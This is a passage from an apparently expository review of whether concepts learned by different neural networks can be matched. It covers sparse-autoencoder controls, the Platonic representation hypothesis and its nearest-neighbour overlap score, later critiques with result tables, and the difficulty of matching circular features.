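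Comparison with a shuffled baseline rules out matches that arise by chance, but not matches between different concepts that tend to occur together. The tongue and mouth latents would easily score above such a baseline because they are truly correlated in the collection.

Untrained networks are another useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often get similar reconstruction and explanation scores on trained and randomly initialised language models. A latent with a readable description therefore may not be something the network learned.

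### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Many researchers expect to find shared concepts because of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It predicts that models converge as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence came from a score called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap.

To compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score, a researcher takes n paired items, finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, and averages the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If a photograph's three nearest neighbours are items 4, 7 and 9 in one model, and its caption's are items 4, 9 and 12 in the other, that pair scores 2/3. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 with the original settings of k = 10 and n = 1,024.

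A score that compares neighbour lists can't identify a concept. Rotating all of a model's activations changes every neuron but leaves the lists unchanged. Two models can also produce the same lists for different reasons. For example, one might place two dog images close together because both show tongues, and the other because both show open mouths. The score could also miss a rare concept that both models share, because the concept hardly affects any distances.

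Tests by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, narrowed the hypothesis considerably. They showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider activations raise the chance scores of measures that compare whole spaces. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair scores higher by chance. The researchers repeatedly shuffled how items were matched between models, redid the search over layers each time, and treated scores within the normal range of the shuffled results as zero. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for whole-space measures. Agreement on which items are neighbours remained, but agreement on the distances between them did not.

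The remaining agreement may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a language model while giving each item more potential neighbours.

| Items to choose from | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models within one modality still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop in overlap between images and text. That overlap stayed stable only when k, the number of neighbours compared, was set to 1% of the collection. With k that large, items can be neighbours just by belonging to the same broad category. The original test also used about 1%, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024 items.

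Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. On reasoning benchmarks, recent models did not follow the earlier trend of stronger models agreeing more with DINOv2, though the trend partly continued on two benchmarks from the original study. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

One of their results fits less well with the idea that the shared structure is coarse. When they compared how the models order all the images by similarity, agreement between images and text was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single ImageNet classes, it was 77% to 85%. Some fine distinctions may therefore be shared, at least when captions are detailed.

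A more favourable account comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They model an activation as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

where Z lists which attributes an input has, M gives their strengths (⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry), and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. Only Z is the same for every model. Inputs that share many attributes become neighbours in all good models, even if distances differ, which would explain the findings of Gröger and colleagues. In support of this, codes from sparse autoencoders often agreed better across modalities than the original activations did.

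This is the closest link between the hypothesis and shared concepts, but it still doesn't match individual latents. In this model, two photographs that share three attributes are about equally close no matter which three they share.

Researchers are still debating what should count as convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the criteria for convergence by strength and considers how likely two independently trained models are to meet each one.

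### Pairs, layers and linear features

All the concept-matching methods need some paired inputs. CoSAE comes closest to doing without them, but its consistency score was 0.000 when it had none. The methods also cannot distinguish features that always occur together in the paired data.

The methods also depend on which layers are compared, so a failed match applies only to those layers. Searching more layers creates the selection problem that Gröger and colleagues describe. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

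Most of the methods assume that a concept is a single direction whose strength can vary. An object's orientation doesn't fit this well, because angles form a circle. A sparse autoencoder might divide the circle into eight arcs of 45 degrees, with one latent for each, and a second autoencoder might place the boundaries 22.5 degrees further round. Each latent would then share half its inputs with its best match in the other autoencoder, giving a correlation of only 0.43 if all angles are equally common. Someone matching latents one at a time with a cutoff of 0.5 would conclude that the two autoencoders had nothing in common, even though both represent the whole circle.
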